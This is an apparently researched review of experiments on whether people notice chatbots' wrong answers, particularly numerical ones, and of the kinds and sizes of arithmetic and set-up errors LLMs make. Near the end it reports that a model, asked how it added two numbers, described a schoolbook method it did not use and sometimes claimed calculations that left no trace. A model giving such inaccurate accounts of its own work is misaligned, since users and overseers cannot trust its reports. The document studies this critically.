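Judged by how often people rejected wrong answers, the bonus and feedback were a great success. They did not just make people suspicious of everything, because people also followed correct answers slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%). But there is no sign that a wrong chatbot did less harm. With a bonus and feedback, people did much better at the puzzles on their own, and the chatbot's errors still cost them more than a quarter of their correct answers, as they did the other group. (The fall may even look larger, but the figures without the chatbot rest on one puzzle per person, so the difference could easily be chance.)

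The most likely explanation is that people worked harder on the puzzles, so they more often had the correct answer in mind when they read the chatbot's wrong one. If so, the incentive mainly improved their knowledge of the right answer, which people need before they can check a chatbot's answer.

Shaw and Nave combined money with feedback, so their study can't show which of the two mattered. Two other papers tested them separately, but not on numerical claims.

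*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested the effect of payment alone in three of its five experiments, which had 3,132 participants in all. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and the researchers chose an AI model that nearly always got them wrong. In one experiment, people without AI answered 28% of the questions correctly, while people who could ask the AI answered only 10% correctly. When a correct answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one cost 10 cents, these figures rose to 33% without AI and 17% with it. Payment helped people with AI a little in all three experiments, but it never came close to making up for the bad advice.

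In this case, the fall in accuracy can't have come from people who would have made the same mistake anyway, because many of them would have given no answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. Admitting ignorance is useful when the question is about, say, the price of a new roof, because it gives people a reason to look the answer up. Access to the chatbot seems to remove that reason. In one experiment, it also raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 out of 100, even though the answers were worse.

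*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether feedback affects how easily an LLM persuades people. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers, and then discussed five of them with an LLM. In the first four conversations, the LLM argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. When people learned after each conversation whether they had been right, a consistently correct LLM persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and people who had received four wrong answers in a row were no more suspicious than those who had received four correct ones.

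Feedback therefore seems to help more than money, although the tasks differed too much for a firm comparison. However, people seldom get feedback in everyday use.

Jones and colleagues also found that reliance was high in the first conversations and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. In the experiment that compared advisers, people followed an LLM's advice 83% of the time and another person's advice 65% of the time.

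### When people can look things up

People had nothing to check the laboratory chatbots against, which might make those chatbots seem unrealistic. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025), participants had a textbook and a search engine. The 177 participants, college students and adult learners, studied introductory statistics with a chatbot that the researchers had programmed to make particular factual errors. They could report a problem by clicking a button under each response, and could earn a small bonus by doing so.

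On average, learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Some may have noticed an error without reporting it, just as some calculator users ignored a wrong result without mentioning it. However, most learners can't have silently corrected the errors, because they answered only 25 to 30% of the practice problems correctly where the chatbot made errors, compared with 60 to 66% for learners whose chatbot made none.

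This gap of about 35 points can't be compared directly with the 14.3 points in Shaw and Nave's first study. Li and colleagues compared a chatbot that made errors with one that didn't, so their gap includes the help that learners missed. The corresponding gap in Shaw and Nave's study is 39.5 points (71.0% versus 31.5%). Li and colleagues also describe their study as quasi-experimental, so differences between the groups may explain part of their gap.

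Some learners described something very like a plausibility check. They saw no need to look up a response that didn't conflict with what they knew. This is a sensible way to save effort, but beginners in statistics know too little for an error to conflict with anything. Other learners thought the chatbot knew better than they did, so they were ready to explain away any conflict.

Learners who trusted the chatbot less reported more of its errors. Learners with little chatbot experience reported fewer, as did non-native English speakers. A later study, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), found that learners detected more logical fallacies when the chatbot wrote less, but they didn't consult other sources more often.

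Easy access to web search doesn't seem to make people check more. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answers, half of them wrong. Participants could visit any website, and a browser extension recorded which sites they visited. Many still accepted wrong answers. Some people checked whatever the chatbot told them and others never did. Whether they checked depended more on their earlier attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, than on the answers.

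If people relied on plausibility checks, we would expect them to look up the strange answers but not the others. Few of the wrong answers in this experiment were strange, however. For example, the chatbot named French Guiana instead of Suriname as the country with the most forest per person. Both are small and thickly forested, so a reader would have no more reason to look up the wrong answer than the right one.

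Participants who consulted another AI system were more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search were not. Participants chose where to look, so this doesn't prove that a second AI is the better check.

### When judging the answer is the task

In all these experiments, the task was to choose a car, solve a puzzle or learn statistics. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, instead asked 38 engineering students directly whether answers were right. The students saw four physics problems, each with a solution by GPT-5.1, a more recent OpenAI model. Two of the solutions were wrong.

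Of the 38 students, 36 rejected one wrong solution and 34 rejected the other, or 92% overall. But 4 students also rejected one of the correct solutions and 12 rejected the other, a false-alarm rate of 21%. The students were thus better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting correct ones. One sentence in the paper's results section mistakenly states the reverse, contradicting the paper's table and discussion section.

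False alarms at this rate would be a nuisance outside the experiment. Half of the solutions the students saw were wrong. If only 5% were wrong and the students judged them the same way, fewer than one in five of their objections would be justified.

The students who used AI most often judged the solutions less accurately. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that people with little chatbot experience reported fewer errors. With 38 students and four problems each, the correlation may not mean much. Or experience may make people better at using chatbots but less inclined to doubt them.

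People don't always catch a chatbot's errors, even when asked to judge its accuracy. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) showed ten chatbot statements about visitors to an online shop to people who all worked with data in some way, and asked them how accurate each statement seemed. Four of the statements were wrong. One said the shop had over 2,000 times as many sessions from the United States as from Colombia, when the true ratio was 1,844. Another gave a percentage for people aged 45 to 70 that the chatbot had actually calculated for all ages.

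Thirty participants who saw only the statements rated the wrong ones 1.63 on average and the correct ones 1.11, on a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). The wrong statements may have scored higher just because they were about different things, but people couldn't tell which were wrong. They had never seen the shop's data, so they had no way to know whether 2,000 was too high. Even someone who knew the shop well might not object to a number that was only 8% too high.

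Another thirty participants also saw the computer code behind the statements, and rated the wrong ones 0.03 on average. A third group saw the steps of each calculation, with any mismatch marked in red. They rated the wrong statements −2.17 and the correct ones 2.79. As with the red figures for the Toyota, the software had already found the error, so participants only had to accept what it marked.

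### How much difference does asking make?

| Study | The error | Did anyone ask whether this answer was right? | Wrong answers people rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatharioti and colleagues, first experiment | Cargo space with the seats up | No | 0 of 27 |
| Shaw and Nave, first study | Tempting answer to a puzzle | No | 20% |
| Li and colleagues (2025) | Factual error about statistics | No, but reports earned a bonus | About 15% |
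| Deutsch and Oca | Wrong option in a physics problem | Yes | 92% |
| Law and colleagues, statements only | Wrong figure or wrong group of people | Yes | Rated as accurate as correct answers |

People rejected at most a fifth of the wrong answers in the first three studies and nearly all of them in the fourth. Being asked to look for errors may account for some of this gap, but the studies also differ in other ways that could explain much of it.

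One difference between the experiments is how much participants knew about the subject. Deutsch and Oca accepted only students who had taken or were taking a course in it. Li and colleagues studied people who were still learning their subject, and Spatharioti and colleagues recruited online workers regardless of what they knew about cars. The participants in Law and colleagues' experiment were used to data but knew nothing about the shop in the experiment, and asking them didn't help.

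The method of checking differed too. The physics problems were multiple choice, so a student could solve the problem and see whether the chatbot had chosen the same option. This is recalculation, not a plausibility check. The 92% therefore shows that trained students can recalculate an answer when they try, but not that they can sense when one looks wrong.

The studies also used different kinds of errors. Shaw and Nave deliberately used wrong answers that most people find tempting. Deutsch and Oca chose wrong solutions that GPT-5.1 gave repeatedly, which may not be the ones that fool students.

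Finally, the students knew that the survey was about AI mistakes, which may have made them suspicious. The false alarms help show how much of the difference suspicion could explain. In Shaw and Nave's first study, people who consulted the chatbot rejected 20% of its wrong answers and 7% of its correct ones, a sensitivity of about 0.6. At the same sensitivity, people suspicious enough to reject 21% of correct answers, as the engineering students did, would catch about 43% of the wrong ones. The students caught 92%, a sensitivity of about 2.2. They were therefore much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious, whether because they knew more, looked harder or had easier errors to find.

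None of these studies showed the same errors to two similar groups and asked only one group whether the answers were right, so we can't say how much asking helps. The results suggest that it mainly helps people who know enough to judge the answer. The low rates of unprompted detection probably understate how many errors these people could catch. Someone with no idea what to expect may only guess when asked.

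### Hardly any test of size

Few of these experiments provide much evidence on whether people notice that a number is the wrong size. The film questions and the physics problems didn't have quantities as answers, and neither did five of the six questions in the study by Yazan and colleagues. The answer to the sixth was a year, and the chatbot gave 2000 instead of 2009. The accounts of the statistics chatbot describe its errors as factual and don't give their size.

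The remaining three studies used wrong quantities. In the puzzles, the wrong number was always the tempting one, whatever its size. The cargo space was probably wrong by a factor of about two. In the statements about the online shop, the one error whose size is clear was only 8%. The simple formula predicts that people would miss most errors this small unless they knew the quantity very well. The low detection rates are therefore not evidence that people would miss a tenfold error.

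The chatbot experiments don't show whether people would catch a very large numerical error. None of them varied the error factor systematically, with either a current or an older model. The calculator experiments did vary the size of the error, but only up to 120%, and many students accepted even errors that large.

The missing experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could give several hundred people a travel plan written by a chatbot, with the 7 km walk to the lake taking 84 minutes in some versions and 42, 14 or 1.4 minutes in others. Half would plan an afternoon around it, and the rest would say whether the time was right. If people who know how fast they walk caught most of the larger errors in both groups, the check would work much as assumed in the formula. If many people planned their afternoon around a 1.4-minute walk but rejected it when asked, that would suggest they don't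 compare the number with anything until asked, and knowing more about walking wouldn't help.

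## Trials of ways to help people check

The hotel guest might believe the chatbot's claim that the 7 km walk to the lake takes 14 minutes because she doesn't know how long it takes to walk 7 km, because she never compares the answer with what she knows, or because she finds the answer odd but trusts the chatbot anyway. A method that helps with one of these problems may not help with the others. Researchers have tried giving people a familiar comparison, making them think before they see the AI's answer, and making them more suspicious.

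A remedy that only makes people quicker to object will also make them reject more correct answers, so we need to know how each trial changed how often people rejected right answers as well as wrong ones.

### Familiar comparisons

Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman (2016), in *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News*, had online workers restate figures from news articles in short sentences called "perspectives". For example, 300 million firearms is about one for every person in the United States, and 400 feet is about the height of a 40-storey building (The Marketing Society, *The power of context*). In three randomised experiments with over 3,200 participants, perspectives made people substantially better at remembering figures from the articles, estimating figures they hadn't seen, and spotting figures the researchers had altered.

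The perspective helps because the reader has a separate idea of how many guns people own. She might accept a figure of 3 billion firearms, but "about nine for every person" should make her doubt it, much as the story about a grandmother helped students doubt an age of 114. Dividing by the population doesn't help by itself, because it changes the number and her guess by the same factor, leaving the error just as large relative to the uncertainty in her guess.

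A good perspective should expose more errors without causing more false alarms, but it could cause them if a reader is wrong about the quantity used for comparison. One of the news stories reported that a storm had left a million people in Honduras homeless, or about 12% of the population. Someone who thinks Honduras has 80 million inhabitants might doubt this correct figure because 12% would seem too high.

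Perspectives might also help people who place a million halfway between a thousand and a billion. If a city with a million residents spends €5 million of its €1 billion budget on cycling, it spends €5 of the €1,000 it has per resident. A reader who can't compare millions with billions can still see that €5 is far less than half of €1,000.

A comparison has to use something the reader knows. *Comparing scalable strategies for generating numerical perspectives* (Cao, Spatharioti and colleagues, 2023) tested three ways of choosing comparisons for amounts of money in American news articles. For a $100 million cut in military spending, the three methods gave "about $0.30 per person", "about the cost of a private high-end jet" and about 0.01% of the military budget. Participants playing the role of editors liked per-person amounts about as much as comparisons fitted to the story, such as the share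 of the military budget, and preferred both to comparisons like the jet. But their preferences varied, and a combination of all three methods did best. The study measured which sentences participants wanted, and these may not be the ones that best expose errors. For example, few readers have any idea what the government should spend per person on a particular item.

Perspectives may also give readers something to compare later numbers with. In *To Put That in Perspective* (Riederer, Hofman and Goldstein, 2018), comparing the areas and populations of countries with those of American states improved comprehension for up to six weeks. Rounding is simpler still. Cao and colleagues report that *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition* (Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein, 2022) found that people remember round numbers better and make better estimates from them.

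Cao and colleagues have built perspectives, which restate a number in familiar terms, into a widely used word processor, and a chatbot could easily add them to its answers. It would have to calculate each one from the figure it had just given. Otherwise it might write that Americans own "3 billion firearms, about one for every person", where the correct comparison would reassure the reader about the wrong total.

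### Estimating in parts

A reader who isn't given a comparison can sometimes build one. Suppose an office manager asks a chatbot how many litres of coffee the staff drink in a year. She has no intuitive sense of the total, so her s is 1 and she would catch only 16% of tenfold errors. But she knows roughly how many people work there (200), how many cups each drinks a day (2), how much a cup holds (0.2 litres) and how many working days there are in a year (220). Multiplying these gives 17,600 litres.

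If s is 0.15 for each factor, her guesses are usually within a factor of 1.4. If the four errors are also independent, an overestimate of one factor often cancels part of an underestimate of another, and the combined spread is:

s = √(0.15² + 0.15² + 0.15² + 0.15²) = 0.30

She now objects to any figure that is too high or too low by more than a factor of 4, instead of a factor of 100. Her chance of catching a tenfold error rises from 16% to 91%, and her false-alarm rate stays at 5%.

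Her errors may not be independent. If she drinks a lot of coffee and assumes her colleagues do too, she may overestimate both the number of cups and their size. In the worst case, all four errors always have the same size and direction. The combined spread is then 4 × 0.15 = 0.60, and she catches only 37% of tenfold errors. If she doesn't realise this and still objects at a factor of four, she catches 75% but also rejects 32% of correct numbers.

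She also has to know the factors well. If s is 0.5 for each, as it was for the populations of countries, the combined spread is 1 and she has gained nothing. She may leave out a factor, such as the days when half the staff work from home.

Asking the chatbot for the factors is risky for a different reason. If she only multiplies them, she will get the chatbot's own total and can detect only a multiplication error. The factors are still useful if she compares each one with her own experience. If the total is ten times too high because the chatbot assumed that a cup holds 2 litres, she will almost certainly notice. But if the error is spread evenly over the four factors, each is only 1.8 times too high, and she has a 37% chance of noticing any one of them.

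The closest experimental evidence is the coronavirus study by Lammers and colleagues, in which people made better forecasts when they estimated the intermediate steps first. But the researchers told them to do this, and most people wouldn't think of it themselves.

### Making people think first

Some designs try to make people form their own view before they accept the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) call these cognitive forcing functions in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. On a quarter of the questions, it overlooked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, which had far more than anything else on the plate.

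Some participants saw the suggestion straight away. Under the forcing designs, people had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

When the AI was wrong, people without forcing removed the ingredient it named 64% of the time and picked the correct one 8% of the time. With forcing, those figures were 48% and 27%. People who had no AI picked correctly on 49% of the same questions, so forcing undid less than half of the harm from the AI's wrong answers.

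Over all the questions, forcing people to think made almost no difference: they chose correctly 57% of the time with it and 56% without. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that people chose correctly on about 67% of the questions with a good suggestion when the design forced them to think, and on about 72% when it didn't. They seem to have lost about as many correct answers by ignoring good suggestions as they gained by ignoring bad ones. Forcing would still be worthwhile where accepting a bad suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a good one.

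Asking people to decide first didn't reliably work better than making them wait or click. A 30-second wait may give people enough time to think of an answer, while the four-second delay in the calculator study may have been too short.

People found the forcing designs more complex, rating them 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also trusted and liked these designs slightly less, though those differences could be chance. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) notes that users gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A company that sells a chatbot has little reason to add 30 seconds to every answer, and users would probably turn the delay off if they could.

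In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 online workers to guess how many beans were in a photographed jar, which held either 403 chickpeas or 856 jellybeans. Each worker guessed, saw advice based on GPT-4o's output, and guessed again. The researchers varied the advised number from very low to very high.

Making an estimate first did little to protect people from bad advice. People who saw the ordinary version moved towards the advice 91% of the time when it was closer to the truth than their own guess, and 85% of the time when it was further away. They were somewhat more selective about adopting it almost completely, doing so 47% of the time with the better advice and 32% with the worse. Across all groups, the average error was 46% before the advice and 47% after it. Always keeping the better of the two numbers would have reduced it to 29%.

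The experiment shows that writing down an estimate is not enough when people have little confidence in it. But a guess at the contents of a jar is a poor basis for judging anyone else's guess, so the experiment doesn't show that the hotel guest would give in so easily if she had just worked out that the walk takes over an hour.

Bo and colleagues also gave one group the LLM's working without the final number, which people had to calculate themselves. People in this group moved towards the worse advice only 57% of the time, but they also moved towards the better advice only 67% of the time. They also spent almost twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first guess. Bo and colleagues suggest that many people didn't think the calculation was worth the effort.

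### Warnings and stated uncertainty

Warnings take much less of the user's time. Another group in the same experiment saw the ordinary advice plus a sentence reminding them to verify it. On difficult logic questions, the reminder reduced acceptance of wrong advice from 56% to 44%, while acceptance of right advice was 71% with the reminder and 66% without it. On the jars, the share of cases in which people adopted worse advice almost completely fell from 32% to 21%, but the share for better advice also fell, from 47% to 39%. Only the fall for worse advice is statistically reliable. The results for logic questions and jars may differ because a reader can go through a logical argument again but can't recount beans from a photograph.

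*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which people sorted pictures of fictitious tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. An AI labelled each sample for them. It was always wrong about one kind of sample, in which the two colours were split 60 to 40, and right about the rest, so it was wrong 17% of the time. The table gives the share of mistakes people made on the samples that the AI got wrong.

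| Warning | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| "80% of the recommendations made by the AI are correct" | 29% | 20% |
| "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" | 29% | 13% |
| General warning that AI can be wrong, second experiment | 30% | 17% |
| The same general warning, third experiment | 35% | 32% |

Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate instead of the accuracy, but results for the two wordings didn't differ reliably. The general warning may help, but not dependably, because it worked in the second experiment and had no reliable effect in the third while the AI was on.

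The warnings had no visible effect on samples that the AI labelled correctly. This is encouraging, but people hardly needed the AI for this task. In the third experiment, those who worked without it made mistakes on only 4% of the samples that misled those who used it. People who doubt a label can examine the sample themselves, but they may have no similar way to check a roofing price.

In the third experiment, more than 80% of participants who had the AI said they had noticed it making errors, and on average they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true figure. They still followed it on many of the samples it got wrong, and people can't tell from an overall error rate which answers to doubt.

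The researchers then switched the AI off. People who had used it without a warning kept making its mistake on 24% of the relevant samples, compared with 15% for people who had been warned and 6% for people who had never had the AI. The unwarned users had partly replaced their own judgement with the AI's. Warnings may prevent this more dependably than they help people catch errors while using the AI.

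In 2026, Li and colleagues tested a chatbot that expressed doubt in every answer. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong responses, but the effect on their learning was mixed, and some stopped engaging with the chatbot. Doubt expressed in every answer can't help users tell wrong answers from right ones. Users may also stop reading it, as Bo and colleagues fear will happen with their reminder. Doubt that appears only where the model is likely to be wrong can work better, as the red figures for the Toyota did. Shorter answers also helped these learners, and they avoid this problem because errors are easier to spot in less text.

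### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Chatbots usually explain their answers, and many now add links to sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested both with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI called Theta gave the wrong answer to half of the questions. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so without an explanation or sources, participants accepted more wrong answers than right ones.

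| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Three sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources without an explanation made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so the sources improved their judgement rather than only making them more cautious. These sources were real and mostly accurate, but a chatbot's links aren't always.

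Yet 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. On questions where Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources and didn't open them. But people chose whether to open a source, so the more careful ones may have done better anyway. Opening one also took about a minute longer per question. The links themselves reassured other people. Among those who saw no explanation, average confidence on questions with a wrong answer was 5.4 out of 7 with sources and 4.9 without.

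Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. Theta's answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, a share of roughly half. Another answer was that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but it gave 64% for skin and 83% for the lungs.

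People accepted 69.7% of these contradictory answers, even though they needed no outside knowledge to see that the answers couldn't be right. They accepted 83.3% of the wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions arose by chance on three questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the gap. Software could compare the numbers within an answer and point out any conflict, as it did in Law and colleagues' experiment with the online shop.

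Other helpful features can make people less suspicious. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), an LLM asked some participants clarifying questions before answering. These participants accepted 76% of right answers unchanged, compared with 61% among the other participants. They also accepted more wrong answers, 52% compared with 39%, and did so more often when the mistake was related to the clarifying question. They may have assumed that the LLM would get something right if it had asked about it.

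### Teaching people where LLMs fail

Users who know which kinds of question a chatbot gets wrong can focus their checking on those. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) taught 20 people the strengths and weaknesses of GPT-3.5. Before and after the lesson, participants said for each of 20 questions whether they would use the AI. Eighteen became better at predicting when it would fail. On elementary mathematics, the share of correct predictions rose from 60% to 92%. But it fell from 50% to 31% on high-school statistics and from 50% to 8% on machine learning, apparently because participants applied the descriptions of weaknesses to questions that didn't fit them.

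The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. They saw the same questions twice, and there was no untaught group for comparison, so some of the improvement may come from practice. An earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues tested similar lessons and found no improvement in how accurately people answered questions with an LLM's help. Stringham and colleagues argue that accuracy is the wrong test, because someone can rightly decide not to trust the LLM and still not know the answer. Distrusting the LLM would be enough for the hotel guest if it led her to open a map.

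Lessons of this kind also make people give up correct answers. Stringham and colleagues count a topic as worth teaching if the model gets at least a third of the questions on it wrong. Someone who stops using the model for such a topic may lose two right answers for every wrong one she avoids. She would do better to keep using it and check the answers more carefully.

As models improve, there are fewer weak topics to teach users about. Stringham and colleagues sorted 4,900 school maths problems by the skill they required. GPT-3.5 had high error rates on five skills, which accounted for 38% of its mistakes. The newer GPT-4o had a high error rate on only one, which accounted for 11%. Most of its other mistakes were on kinds of problem it usually got right, so a lesson about weak topics would not have prompted users to check them.

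## Tests of the numerical errors AI systems make

A hotel guest who knows how fast she walks can't catch a wrong walking time that is nearly right. How well plausibility checks protect her therefore depends on how far off a chatbot's wrong numbers usually are. Researchers have tested the arithmetic of LLMs for years, but they mostly count wrong answers and seldom report the size of the errors. Often the best evidence of their size is a single mistake that a paper prints as an example.

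### Why slips in multiplication look right

In early 2023, Dziri, Lu and colleagues tested several LLMs on multiplying whole numbers (*Faith and Fate*, 2023). GPT-4, then the best of them, correctly multiplied 59% of pairs of three-digit numbers, and its accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers grew longer. But even when an answer was wrong, its first and last digits and its order of magnitude were often right.

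Dziri and colleagues explain this by which input digits each digit of the product depends on. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a number ending in 2 times a number ending in 9 always ends in 8. The first digit depends mostly on the first digits of the two numbers. A middle digit depends on nearly all the digits of both numbers, and on carries. A model can therefore learn the patterns at both ends from examples without learning to multiply.

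*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) gives a typical error by Qwen3-8B, a small model. To multiply 62 by 79, the model correctly calculated 9 × 62 = 558 and 70 × 62 = 4,340, but added them to get 4,858 instead of 4,898. Someone checking the size might estimate 60 × 80 = 4,800, which is closer to the wrong answer than to the right one. An odd-or-even check would also miss the error, because both answers are even. The error is only 0.8%. Even someone with a spread (s) of 0.03, about as precise as the students who compared sums with 100, would object to the wrong answer no more often than to the right one.

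An old bookkeeper's trick called casting out nines does catch the error of giving 62 × 79 as 4,858 instead of 4,898. The method is to add up a number's digits, repeating until only one digit is left. This reduces 62 to 8 and 79 to 7. Multiplying 8 by 7 gives 56, which reduces to 2, so the correct product must also reduce to 2. 4,898 does, but 4,858 reduces to 7. This is a form of recalculation, though, and few people would do it for a number in a chatbot's answer.

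*Large Language Models* (2026) includes two similar errors, 299 × 89 = 26,911 (the correct answer is 26,611) and 378 × 64 = 24,072 (the correct answer is 24,192). Both wrong answers are within about 1% of the correct ones and have the correct last digit.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) helps explain why a model might make errors like these. Researchers at the AI company looked inside its model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found one path that estimated the sum and another that computed its last digit. An estimate of about 92 and a last digit of 5 together give 95. If the estimate were 101 instead, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 105, which is ten too high, like the false sum 27 + 16 = 53 that slowed down psychology students. Anthropic doesn't report such an error, but this way of adding would tend to produce errors with a correct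 last digit and roughly the right size.

When the researchers asked the model how it had added the numbers, it described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. On harder problems, such as finding the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that they found no trace of. Users therefore can't rely on the model's account to find out where a calculation went wrong.

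Other models seem to add in a similar way. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized LLMs represent numbers as a helix, where each number has both a height and a position around the turn. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, describes a model that adds by computing several remainders in parallel, including those after division by 2 and by 10. The first remainder shows whether the sum is odd or even, and the second is its last digit. When a model gets these remainders right, the odd-or-even check cannot detect any other error in the sum.

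### With and without a calculator

Models released since 2023 still make mistakes in long calculations without a calculator. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) tested models from four developers on the same multiplications, presented as text, as pictures and, where possible, as sound. It scored difficulty as the total number of digits times the number of nonzero digits, which gives 16 for 47 × 36 and 100 for two five-digit numbers without zeros. Accuracy was often close to zero for scores above 100. The models could read or hear the numbers almost perfectly, so the problem was in the calculation.

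*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) tested more recent models on 44 kinds of basic task, such as adding fractions, comparing decimals and counting digits. The table shows the percentage of answers that were exactly right.

| Model | Shorter numbers | Longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 92.5% | 63.4% |
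| Gemini 3, extended reasoning | 86.4% | 85.0% |

Extended reasoning, in which the model works through the problem at length before answering, nearly removed the gap between shorter and longer numbers. But it took about 21 times as much text per question and made Gemini 3 somewhat worse on the shorter numbers.

Ni also counted individual digits. On the shorter numbers, GPT-5.4 got 89.5% of digits right, so its wrong answers must have had about half of their digits right. Digit accuracy doesn't measure the size of the errors, because a wrong tens digit in a five-digit number changes it by less than 1%, while a wrong first digit can double it.

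Ni's results for word problems are harder to believe. Gemini 3 with minimal reasoning scored only 26.4% on variations of school problems, although Ni notes that leading models get more than 95% of the original problems right. Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher on problems with an extra clause (85.5%) than on those without one (75.7%). The way the test recorded answers may explain these scores better than poor arithmetic does.

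A model that can write and run a program doesn't have to do the arithmetic itself. In *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), models had to count arrangements in diagrams, such as the ways of joining points on a grid into pairs. The counts soon become far too large to find by listing every case. When the main model wrote code, it got 93% of the answers right from pictures and 96% from text descriptions. Every program it wrote from a picture ran successfully, so it got the other 7% of those answers wrong by misreading the picture or writing a program that computed the wrong thing.

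### Slips and errors of set-up

A calculator prevents arithmetic slips but not set-up errors, such as a wrong formula, a misread input or a figure in the wrong unit. Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, counted the two separately. When a model got a word problem wrong, they turned its reasoning into a computer program and ran it. If the program gave the right answer, the model had only made an arithmetic slip or miscopied a number. If not, its reasoning was wrong.

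In one test, researchers replaced the numbers in 100 school problems with larger ones, up to the millions. With the largest numbers, GPT-3.5 Turbo made slips in 38.6% of its answers and set-up errors in 17.3%. GPT-4o made each kind of error in about 5%. The newer o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, made at most two slips per 100 problems, whatever the size of the numbers, but four to six set-up errors.

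The last figure may be too high. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that bad questions and wrong answer keys accounted for most of the apparent errors on most of the tests it examined. In Shrestha and colleagues' study, GPT-4o, o3-mini and a much smaller model each failed on 4 or 5 of the 100 original problems. Such similar results would be less surprising if a few of the problems were faulty.

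Medical calculations show the same split more clearly, because each requires both the right formula and the right details from a patient's notes. In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) gave several models 940 of these calculations and had an AI grader label the errors. The table shows how many errors Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, made when it reasoned in words, ran code, looked up the formula, or both looked up the formula and ran code.

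| Error | Words only | Code | Formula looked up | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 426 | 91 | 318 | 74 |
| Wrong formula | 757 | 776 | 211 | 170 |
| Unit conversion | 204 | 181 | 107 | 83 |
| Wrong value from the notes | 301 | 416 | 213 | 237 |

Code removed almost four-fifths of the arithmetic errors but none of the wrong formulas. The counts are approximate because the grader and human experts agreed only about three-quarters of the time on most kinds of error.

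A newer test had a similar outcome, with higher accuracy. In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 looked up the rules for 55 medical calculations and wrote a program for each. A small model then read the patients' notes and filled in the values. This system got 86.7% of 1,100 cases right, compared with 69.5% when the small model did everything itself. Zhong and colleagues cite a similar result, 86.2%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 running its own code.

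In 80 of the 146 cases that the system got wrong, the small model had misread the notes. The other 66 errors came from the program or from details such as rounding, dates and the format of the answer. One program had to convert a dose of hydrocortisone into another steroid. It searched the drug's name for "cortisone", found it inside "hydrocortisone" and used the rule for the wrong drug. It gave 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg, which is 19% too low. The program multiplied correctly, and hardly any patient could tell that the dose was wrong.

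A program's accuracy also depends on the rules it encodes. Programs that GPT-5.5 wrote from memory gave the right answer in only 74.5% of cases, even with perfect inputs. Looking up the rules and correcting the programs after trial runs raised this to 94.9%.

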